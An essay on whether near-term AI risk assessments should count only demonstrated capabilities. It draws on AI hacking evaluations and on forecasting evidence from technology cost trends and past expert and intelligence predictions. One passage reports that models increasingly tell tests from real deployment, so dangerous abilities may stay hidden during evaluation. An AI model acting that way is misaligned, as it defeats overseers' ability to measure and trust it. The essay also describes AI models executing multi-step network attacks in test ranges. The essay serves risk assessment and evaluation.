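# Should near-term AI risk assessments be restricted to currently demonstrated capabilities?

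## What the question means

A near-term AI risk assessment is a written judgement of the harm that AI systems could cause, or help people cause, over roughly the next six months to three years. Governments use these assessments to decide where to spend on defence, and AI companies write them before releasing a new model. The people who produce them disagree about whether to count only abilities that AI systems have already shown, or to include abilities that no system has yet but that current rates of improvement make likely within the period.

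Suppose ministers ask a national cyber agency in January what AI will let attackers do over the next two years. The analysts have test scores for existing models, reports on recent break-ins and a record of how fast the scores have climbed. They have no access to the models attackers will be using by the end of the period, because nobody has built them yet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a real assessment of this kind, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024. It looked two years ahead and assumed no significant breakthrough in that time. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, warns that technical surprise is likely, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from autumn 2026, makes projections to 2028.

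The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. For this agency it extends to two years, which is a long time in a field where a leading model can lose its lead within months.

### What counts as demonstrated

A demonstrated capability is something people have observed an AI system do, in a test or in real use, by the date of the assessment. But people use the word "demonstrated" for several different things, and much of the argument comes from mixing them up.

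Evidence about AI hacking can concern a model's underlying ability, its elicited performance, its use or the resulting harm, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the next. Underlying ability is the best the model could do under the most favourable conditions, and nobody observes it directly. Testers see elicited performance. Elicitation is the effort they put into drawing out a model's best work through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training, and too little effort gets a poor result from a strong model. Use is what criminals and spies actually do with the model. Harm is the damage that follows, such as money stolen or hospitals knocked offline.

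In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria (2026) gives a good example of the gap between what AI can do and what attackers use it for. He finds attackers using AI to polish phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack. He has not seen a rise in their use of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed and probably does not know about. He guesses that attackers don't need AI to find new flaws because flaws several years old still get them in. This is one practitioner's impression, not a survey, but the reasoning is plausible, and it would hold even if every model on the market could find zero-days on request.

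Evidence that people use AI to cause harm is also different from evidence of how much harm results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes AI-made content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe the damage is as limited. So someone who says that AI "has not been shown" to do something may mean that no laboratory has seen it, that no attacker has tried it, or that nobody has measured the harm. An assessor who accepts only measured harm as evidence will be working from a much older picture of what AI can do than one who accepts laboratory results.

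### Why a test score can mislead

If the agency chooses laboratory results as its standard, it still has to decide how far to trust them, because they can be wrong in either direction.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for its 2023 AI summit, notes that researchers and users often find abilities that testing before release had missed. It lists ways to get more from a finished model: better prompts, better tools, new training data for a particular field, and better "scaffolds", the software that lets a model plan and act in steps. None of these needs the enormous computing power used in the original training, so many people can afford them.

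Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, recently tested 18 AI models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded. Then, as Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026), an inexpensive harness (the software around a model) closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. After the first result, an analyst would have listed only Mythos as a demonstrated danger. The second result made that list badly out of date, though no new model was involved.

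Computing budget matters at least as much. The reason is easier to see with a measure of ability that testers now use, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds four times in five on tasks that would take an expert two hours. The figure describes the difficulty of the work, and the model itself may finish much faster or slower.

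Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, measured the same models on hacking tasks with different limits on how many tokens they could use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit roughly determines how long it can work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. If a model's score is still rising when the testers stop it, the score is only a lower bound. The higher limit also made progress look faster, with a fitted trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year. That should also worry people who extrapolate, since the rate of progress they project forward depends partly on the token limit the testers chose.

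Extra budget does not help on every task. On a healthcare test, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking, where an attack either succeeds or fails.

Tests can also become too easy to measure the full extent of a model's abilities. In May 2026 AISI reported that two new models were succeeding nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its hacking suites, which take an expert up to 12 hours. The suite could not measure the models' abilities beyond that point. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have more often been distinguishing tests from real deployment, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden during testing.

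*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) spells out the assumption behind these tests. Testers rarely try the dangerous task itself. They use a safer proxy task, and if they cannot get the model to do it, they infer that the model cannot do the dangerous task either. This inference fails if the testers did a poor job of elicitation, or if the model could cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task.

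Laboratory success can also overstate what a model can do in the real world. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

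That reservation was fair, but it soon became outdated. By 1 December 2026 the institute had a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against being used for hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

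*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, sensibly advises matching how hard testers push a model to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. On that view, a single model can have one demonstrated level of capability for a lone criminal and a higher one for a hostile state. The Forum also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, since outsiders keep finding better techniques after a release. Even an assessor who wants to avoid forecasting therefore has to guess how long a result will remain valid.

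### Three rules for what to include

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means available, such as a search engine, a textbook or existing hacking software. The most direct way to measure it is to set two groups the same task, give only one of them the model, and compare success rates. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help novices with phishing and similar tricks more than it helped skilled state hackers, because the novices had less skill to begin with. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stated safeguards when a model reaches it. Several AI developers have written such thresholds into their safety policies.

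The strictest scope for an assessment includes only demonstrated abilities. Using such an assessment to plan for the next two years is present-capability anchoring, which means assessing future risk as if abilities will stay at the level already demonstrated. Statisticians call the numerical version a no-change forecast, in which the predicted value equals the latest observed one.

A more cautious rule adds a safety buffer, so that assessors raise the alarm before the ability measured in tests reaches the level they consider dangerous. They still make no prediction about the future.

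The most ambitious rule requires explicit forecasts with probabilities. Forecasters usually start with trend extrapolation, which estimates a future level by assuming that the measured rate of past change will continue. Careful forecasters then widen the range of estimates in case the trend speeds up or breaks.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the agency sets its threshold at an 80% time horizon of 16 hours because it believes that a model at that level would let an unskilled criminal, working alone, break into a mid-sized company. Testers find that today's best model has a horizon of 5 hours, and past scores suggest that the figure doubles every 8 months.

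Under the demonstrated-only rule, the attack stays out of the two-year assessment because 5 hours is less than 16. Under the buffer rule, suppose the agency uses a safety margin of a factor of four and raises the alarm at 4 hours. The model has passed that threshold, so the agency acts as though the danger had arrived. The forecaster calculates that going from 5 hours to 16 takes log₂(16/5), or about 1.7, doublings, which at 8 months each is a little over 13 months. Allowing for doublings that might come faster or slower than in the past, she reports a 10% chance of crossing the 16-hour threshold within six months, 45% within a year and 80% within two.

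Now change the test result to 3 hours and leave everything else alone.

| Rule | Best model measured at 5 hours | Best model measured at 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated abilities only | Leave the attack out | Leave the attack out |
| Buffer, with the alarm at 4 hours | Act now | No action yet |
| Forecast | Crossing in about 13 months; 80% within two years | Crossing in about 19 months; 60% within two years |

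With the lower score, the buffer rule is not triggered, even though the threat is still more likely than not to arrive within the period. The buffer's factor of four covers two doublings, or 16 months of growth, but the ministers asked about 24 months. To cover the whole period, the agency would need a factor of eight, and it could only know that by estimating the rate of growth. A buffer meant to allow for progress is therefore a forecast that doesn't state its probabilities.

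Buffers are also meant to absorb measurement errors, and a factor of four may be too small for that as well. AISI found that a bigger token budget alone raised the measured result from about 2 hours to about 14, a factor of seven. A new model could also exceed the entire buffer before the next round of testing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap will be between the early signs of a dangerous ability and the ability itself.

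Defenders of the strict rule can answer the charge that they assume no change by issuing a new assessment every few months, so that each one is only slightly out of date. Whether that works depends on lead time, which is how long a protective measure takes to put in place once someone has decided on it. Frequent updates are enough if a software fix takes a week. But if replacing old equipment takes 18 months and the threshold was 13 months away when the ministers asked, the replacement would finish five months too late even if the agency had started that day.

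### What could settle the disagreement

The best reason to consider only demonstrated abilities is that they have been observed, while forecasts of AI abilities may have little evidence behind them. Barnett and Thiergart, who want strict regulation, conceded in 2024 that forecasts built on capability tests had no track record, and the Frontier Model Forum advises treating projections of future ability as "indicative only". Acting on a bad forecast can also leave a country stuck with measures that do not work. The strongest argument for including forecasts is that the question is about the future. Models improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates, so an assessor who waits for that evidence may report a danger only after it has harmed people. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma".

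Both reasons are good, and evidence can do more than abstract argument to decide between them. The obvious way to compare the methods' accuracy is to work out what each would have predicted at some past date and check the predictions against what happened. The no-change forecast is a natural baseline, because a trend forecast adds nothing unless it is more accurate than that.

The direction of a forecast's errors matters as well as their size. As long as abilities are rising, a no-change forecast can only underestimate them, whereas a trend forecast can err in either direction. Two methods with the same average error could therefore have very different consequences for an agency, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm wastes money, may restrict useful research and makes the next warning easier to ignore, while a missed threat allows an attack to do damage before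 anyone has prepared for it. An assessor might reasonably accept a less accurate method if its mistakes did much less harm.

Any such scoring has to judge predictions about what models can do separately from predictions about the attacks that will follow. Suppose an analyst predicted in 2024 that models would soon find and exploit software flaws unaided, and therefore expected a wave of zero-day attacks. She would have been right about the ability, but on Sanabria's account the wave had not occurred by September 2026.

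## Cost and performance records: when a trend beats a no-change forecast

AI risk assessments have too short a history to show on their own whether anchoring or extrapolation is more accurate. For other technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer, researchers have collected decades of cost data, enough to test both methods against what happened. Which method was more accurate depended on how fast a technology was improving compared with how erratic the improvement was, and on how many years of data the forecaster had.

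### Drift and random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe changes in a technology's cost with two numbers. They use the natural logarithm of the cost, because logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size (its standard deviation) is K. A drift of −0.10 means the technology gets about 10% cheaper a year. A shock might come from a raw material shortage or an unusually good invention. Shocks do not fade in this model, so one that raises the cost this year also raises the expected cost in every later year. The same model can describe a growing ability, with a positive μ.

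Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the value T years ahead. Over that period, its logarithm will change by μT plus the sum of T shocks.

The no-change forecast misses all of this. If the shocks are independent of one another, their variances add up to K²T, and the expected squared error is

μ²T² + K²T

The trend forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past annual changes. Those changes contained shocks too, so the estimate is off by an amount with variance K²/m. Projecting it T years ahead multiplies the mistake by T, and its square by T². The expected squared error is therefore

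K²T + K²T²/m

Both expressions contain K²T, the future luck that neither forecaster can foresee. Cancel it, divide what remains by T², and the trend has the smaller error when μ² is greater than K²/m, or

|μ| > K/√m

The same method has the smaller error at every forecast horizon T, though the gap between the two errors grows with T². In this model, an assessor who trusts a trend for the next six months therefore has no reason to switch to a no-change forecast for the next three years.

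K/√m is also the standard error of the estimated drift, so the trend forecast beats a no-change forecast when the true drift is larger than one standard error. Scientists usually call an effect significant only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, so a trend can be worth extrapolating even when it is not statistically significant.

In this example, the drift is 0.3, or growth of about 35% a year, and K is 0.5, so a typical year ends up a factor of 1.65 above or below the trend. The forecast is for two years ahead. The table shows the expected squared errors and includes, for comparison, a third method that projects only half of the measured drift.

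| Forecast | With 4 past changes | With 2 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full trend | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Half the measured trend | 0.65 | 0.72 |

With four past changes, the trend forecast beats the no-change forecast. With two, the estimate of the drift is so noisy that predicting no change works better. But the half-trend forecast beats both in both columns. Halving the estimate cuts the squared error from noise by three quarters while still capturing half of the real growth. A short record is therefore a reason to discount a trend, but usually not a good reason to set it to zero.

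### What this means for short AI records

AI test series are short, though a large number of scores can make them look longer. The average of m annual changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between do not affect it. For estimating this average, scores for 20 models released over two years amount to two years of data. Splitting the record into quarters does not help, because the drift per quarter shrinks along with the shocks, and the condition for a trend to beat a no-change forecast stays exactly the same. Testing more models does reduce errors in the scores and gives a better estimate of how large the shocks are.

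That second benefit matters because a forecaster with few data points does not know K either. Farmer and Lafond show that estimating K from the same m changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With five changes, the expected squared error doubles. With three or fewer, it is not finite, and a stated margin of error is close to a guess.

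A trend estimated from a short record can still beat a no-change forecast if the trend is fast enough. The imaginary cyber agency in the previous section believed that models' time horizons double every 8 months, which is a drift of about 1.04 a year. Even with only two years of data, the no-change forecast would do better only if K were above 1.47. In a typical year, ability would then have to end up more than four times as high as the trend predicted, or less than a quarter as high.

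This assumes that the scores measure the same thing throughout. AISI found that changing the testers' token budget can alter the measured rate of progress, and averaging does not remove this kind of error. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with their products, because televisions improved so much over the decades that "one television" was hardly a constant unit.

### Fifty-three technologies, forecast in hindsight

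To test whether real technologies behave like the model, Farmer and Lafond used hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. For each technology, they started from every possible past year, estimated the drift from the five most recent annual changes and projected it forward. This produced 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, probably because shocks tend to persist, with one bad year often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors at all 20 horizons. The 0.63 figure should not be given too much weight, because they chose it to fit those errors and the average estimated from individual technologies was only about 0.25.

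Runs of this kind make trend forecasting harder, because a forecaster may mistake a lucky streak for steady progress. If the value of 0.63 is right, the figures in the two-year example become 1.09 for no change and 1.03 for a trend estimated from four past changes. A trend estimated from three past changes now narrowly loses to no change, though it would narrowly win if the shocks were independent. The horizon also no longer cancels exactly. With a long record, the drift has to be about 40% larger than K/√m for the trend to win at long horizons.

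Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in the trend forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data for those horizons. Their data therefore give no reason to think that trend forecasts are systematically too optimistic over six months to three years.

They also published each technology's drift (μ) and shock size (K). Dividing K² by μ² gives the number of past annual changes at which the trend and no-change forecasts perform equally well. The table shows this number for six technologies, using rounded figures and treating shocks as independent.

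| Technology | Drift per year | Shock size K | Past changes needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 3 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 16 |
| Crude oil | +0.01 | 0.07 | 49 |

One year of data was more than enough for a trend forecast to beat a no-change forecast for transistors, but for crude oil, almost 50 years of data would only let it match the no-change forecast.

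Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Across the dataset, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. If that relationship held for the cyber agency's models, K would be about 0.81. A forecast two years ahead from two years of data would then typically be wrong by a factor of 5 if it followed the trend, and by a factor of 11 if it assumed no change. This is a stretch, because the relationship comes from product costs and no product in the data improved as fast as the agency's models. Still, it illustrates how a trend forecast can be clearly better than a no-change forecast and still be off by a lot.

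### Did the selection favour trends?

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies favored the trend forecast to some extent. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But a no-change forecast does best on technologies without a trend, so this removed many of its best cases. They also judged significance on each technology's full record, including the years that the hindcasts then tried to predict, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have drawn up the same list.

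The original collection was not a random sample either. Researchers took what they could find in the published literature, including many industrial chemicals from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, and people tend to publish cost curves for things that are getting cheaper.

The hindcasts are good evidence that steady improvement in a technology tends to continue, with forecast errors of a predictable size, but they provide little evidence about whether a technology picked at random will improve at all. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant inflation-adjusted costs, and only a select group has had the exponential declines that make trend forecasting worthwhile.

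Some energy prices have a long-term trend and others don't. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and in Farmer and Lafond's data it is about the same as in 1890. Mining technology got much better over that time, but miners also used up the coal that was easy to reach. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper per year since 1980. Their price per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

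Nuclear power started at almost the same time as solar. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use two years later, on a satellite. Yet the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. Both were new, scientific and exciting, so nobody could have told them apart by their general promise, and for several decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. But the two technologies' cost records did differ, and a forecaster who extended the nuclear trend would have correctly predicted that costs would keep rising.

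An assessor of AI therefore has to show that the particular quantity being forecast has a trend. Scores on hacking tests might have one, as solar prices do, while losses from fraud have none, like the price of coal. A steep trend in test scores would be no evidence of a trend in fraud losses.

### Do better formulas or experts help?

Researchers have tried to improve on drawing a straight line through past data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. In a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted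 so badly that the researchers removed it from the final comparison. Models often fit well and predict badly when they have more parameters than a short record can support.

Differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between forecasting formulas.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) examined Wright's law more closely, using 51 technologies. Its forecasts were given the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, they were only slightly better than those of the simple time trend.

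The reason is that cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate, and then the two laws make the same prediction. For solar, the logarithm of cumulative production in their data rose by 0.318 a year and the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121. Dividing the second by the first gives an exponent of −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplied the price by 2 to the power of −0.38, or about 0.77. Cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall in price per doubling is the same trend as an 11% fall per year. The two laws' predictions would differ only if the growth rate of production changed.

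The equivalent for AI would be a formula that predicts ability from the computing power or money used in training. If those inputs keep growing steadily, including them in the forecast will probably add little accuracy. Including them becomes useful when an assessor has reason to think their growth is about to speed up or slow down.

Young technologies are harder to forecast with any of these formulas. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on machines that make hydrogen from water, finds that reasonable models with the same assumed learning rate can give materially different cost projections, depending on choices such as whether experience in one region or with one design helps the others. Way and colleagues' forecasts for the same machines were less accurate than those for solar, wind or batteries because the record was short and volatile, but the wide ranges they gave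 reflected that.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts were made in various earlier years, some by experts and some using Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were generally closer, even though experts know about things that have not reached the data yet.

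CMCC, the climate research centre where one of the researchers worked, reports in its summary *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that both methods underestimated progress in five of the six technologies. Wherever a trend model projected a fall in cost and the actual fall was larger, a no-change forecast would have been even further off.

The six tests are a small sample, and they are not independent because all the technologies belonged to the energy sector, where the same government policies and market forces could speed them all up together. The horizons were ten years at most. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that expert judgement will correct a trend that is running too fast, since the trend forecasts underestimated progress and the experts underestimated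 it by more.

### Forecasting that solar would stop growing

The best-known failure of something close to a no-change forecast comes from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a blog post about a much-shared graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, describes how the agency's New Policies Scenario projected that the solar capacity installed worldwide each year would stay at about its current level. Installations then grew rapidly. The next year's edition started from the new, higher level and again projected almost no change.

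The IEA updated its projections every year, and each edition was accurate about the present, but a reader planning a factory or a power grid several years ahead still got a figure that was far too low each time. This matters for the argument that AI risk assessments can be limited to demonstrated capabilities if they are updated often.

pv magazine covered a study of every edition of the agency's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022. The study found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were much too low. Total demand changes slowly, so assuming little change produces only small errors. Solar had a large drift, which makes the no-change error grow with the square of the horizon.

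Commercial forecasters, whose clients pay for accuracy, also underestimated solar growth over periods as short as two years. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* gives two examples from 2019. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected installations of 124 to 157 gigawatts in 2021, but later raised this to 160 to 209. Its rival Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but the industry passed that level within about two years.

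Energy modellers call the figures in such reports "projections" because they show what follows from certain assumptions about policy, and a government can change its policies, so it would be unfair to treat every figure as a failed prediction. But Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, and even the most favourable assumptions gave less than 6% a year. The average projection was 2.6%, and the actual figure was 15%. Over ten years, costs fall by about 23% at the average projected rate and about 80% at the actual rate.

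A flat projection appeared again in the IEA's 2025 outlook. pv magazine reports that one scenario, which counts only policies already in place, had annual solar additions staying at around their 2024 level and averaging 540 gigawatts through 2035. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reports that the agency counted more than 600 gigawatts of additions in 2025, about 12% more than the year before.

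This time, though, the no-change forecast may be right. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports that total renewable additions fell in 2026, with a surge expected from 2027. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives the agency's latest forecast for 2026 to 2031, which works out at about 600 gigawatts a year, roughly the 2025 level. A method that has been wrong for 20 years will look accurate in the year the trend changes, but one dip is not enough to show whether it has changed.

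### When trends break

Trends do stop, and processor clock speed is probably the clearest case. Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor can take per second. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from about 0.1 gigahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, growing roughly 44% a year. Three more years at that rate would have produced chips of about 11 gigahertz. In 2007 Intel's desktop chips were no faster by this measure than in 2004, and by 2024 the fastest had reached only about 6 gigahertz.

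Heat was the main reason the trend in clock speed broke. For years, engineers who made transistors smaller could also lower the voltage, so chips ran faster without getting much hotter. By about 2004 they could not lower the voltage much further without wasting current, and each increase in speed produced more heat than an ordinary computer could get rid of. Manufacturers put several processors on one chip instead. The number of transistors per chip kept growing throughout, so a forecaster would have been badly wrong about clock speed but not about transistor counts.

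Statisticians call a lasting change in the drift a structural break. Farmer and Lafond did not remove or adjust for the several breaks in their data, so the errors they report already include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

It is possible to work out how likely a break has to be before the no-change forecast becomes the better choice. Suppose that there is a probability p that progress stops completely on the day of the forecast. If it does, the trend forecaster makes the error μT that the no-change forecaster would otherwise have made. Averaging over both possibilities, the trend still wins when

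(1 − 2p)μ² > K²/m

With a very long record, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the trend beats a no-change forecast unless the chance of a complete stop is above 50%. That limit falls to about 15% in the earlier example, with a drift of 0.3 and four past changes, and to about 35% for the cyber agency, with K at 0.81 and two years of data. To justify a no-change forecast, an assessor therefore needs to think that a break is quite likely, and soon, rather than just possible. A partial slowdown would add less error to the trend forecast, so it would have to be more likely still.

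A trend can also break by speeding up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of space launch costs, reports a statistical test suggesting that progress has sped up since 2010. Meng and colleagues say structural change probably explains why nearly all their forecasts were too pessimistic. When a trend accelerates, the trend forecast underestimates progress, and the no-change forecast underestimates it even more.

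A break in a trend is hard to recognise as it happens. Solar costs rose for several years before 2010, and an analyst looking only at those years might well have concluded that the long decline was over. The rise was mostly due to a shortage of the silicon used in the cells, and prices soon returned to their old path. A forecaster who uses only recent data will notice a real break quickly but will also mistake episodes like this one for breaks. Five flat years bring the estimated drift to zero with a five-year window, but reduce it by less than a third with a 16-year window. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer windows gave smaller errors, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. This suggests that mistaking noise for a break was a more common problem than recognising a real break late, at least for these products.

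A trend can also end more gradually, through saturation. Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, which begins like exponential growth and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. At 10% of the ceiling, growth is still at 90% of its original rate, and ordinary noise in the data makes the curve indistinguishable from an exponential. At the halfway point, the rate has halved. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies of trend extrapolation, note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve and that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

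Scores sometimes level off because a test has run out of difficult tasks, as the AISI hacking suite did, and this can be mistaken for a real slowdown in progress.

Adding a guessed limit to a trend can make a forecast less accurate. Many of the energy models behind those 2,905 solar projections used Wright's law, which would have predicted costs fairly well on its own. But the modellers added limits on how fast solar could spread and "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. Real prices repeatedly fell below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for them. They mention a forecast published in 2010 that applied Wright's law without extra limits and was far more accurate about 2020 than any of the models. Processor designers around 2004 had a much better reason to expect a slowdown, because they could measure the heat their chips produced.

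## Expert predictions and threat estimates scored afterwards

Cost forecasts are easy to score because they can be compared with each year's actual costs. Security planners more often get predictions in words, such as "armies will use robotic scouts by 2020", and someone must later judge whether they came true. Researchers have scored several collections of technology predictions this way. Governments have also published enough old intelligence estimates to show where some of the best-known ones went wrong.

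### Three collections of technology predictions

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, gathered forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report, a US Army study and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements and asked 10 senior Army scientists to score how far each had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The average score was 0.76.

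Statements about information technologies (sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87. Those about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The category of weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50, partly because some of its forecasters contradicted each other. One predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted a laser on a combat aircraft that could destroy another aircraft. They also disagreed about electromagnetic guns, so at least two of the category's nine statements had to be wrong.

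An older set of forecasts shows a similar gap. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts correct, but fewer than half in the other fields. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were about right on computing and badly overconfident on the rest. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their capabilities and costs were already following steady trends in 1967. This is plausible and fits the hindcasts of technology costs.

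The third collection, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found much lower success rates, of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. But it too found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others. All three collections therefore give some reason to expect AI to be easier to forecast than most technologies.

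### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The researchers used very different rules for what counts as a success.

| Collection | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | A working system anywhere in the world by 2020, even an experimental one, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Albright | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computing and communication |
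| Fye and colleagues | The event happened close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would arrive in 2020. Because the horizon is 25 years, Fye and colleagues would accept any date within seven and a half years of 2020. If the technology arrived in 2010, the forecast would be a success for Kott and Perconti but a failure for Fye and colleagues. If it arrived in 2024, the verdicts would be reversed. Neither rule is wrong, but under Kott and Perconti's rule a forecast counts as a full success even if the technology arrives ten years early, and a weapon that arrives that early is the sort of surprise security planners most want to avoid.

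Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well was scored as a claim that it would be. This penalized careful forecasters, but Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to judge, which probably raised the average score.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An assessor with a two-year horizon usually needs to know when. The forecasts in their collection were as likely to date an event too early as too late, which does not support the common belief that technology forecasters are usually too optimistic.

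None of the three collections directly tests present-capability anchoring, because nobody scored a no-change forecast alongside the experts. Kott and Perconti's list would be an unfair test of such a forecast, because the forecasters wrote down things they expected to change and left out thousands that stayed the same. A 1990s analyst who expected no new technology would have answered "no" to nearly every statement on the list and scored about 0.24. Some items were also not new. One statement predicted a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force already had in the early 1990s.

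The list also leaves out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which Kott and Perconti consider a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts. Counting these technologies would lower the experts' score, but an analyst who predicted no change would have missed them too.

A fair test would start with a neutral list of possible developments and ask both forecasters about every item. A 1981 study came closer to this. Its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care, predicted that nine would happen and nine would not, and were right about 13. Scored forecasts of AI progress come closer still, because many concern a numerical result on a named test.

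### The first Soviet atomic bomb

Most technology forecasters predict work that other people will eventually publish or sell. Intelligence analysts also have to estimate what an adversary has already done and is hiding.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, almost four years before the date the CIA considered most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimate through the agency's reports. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. They repeated those dates in a report issued five days before the test.

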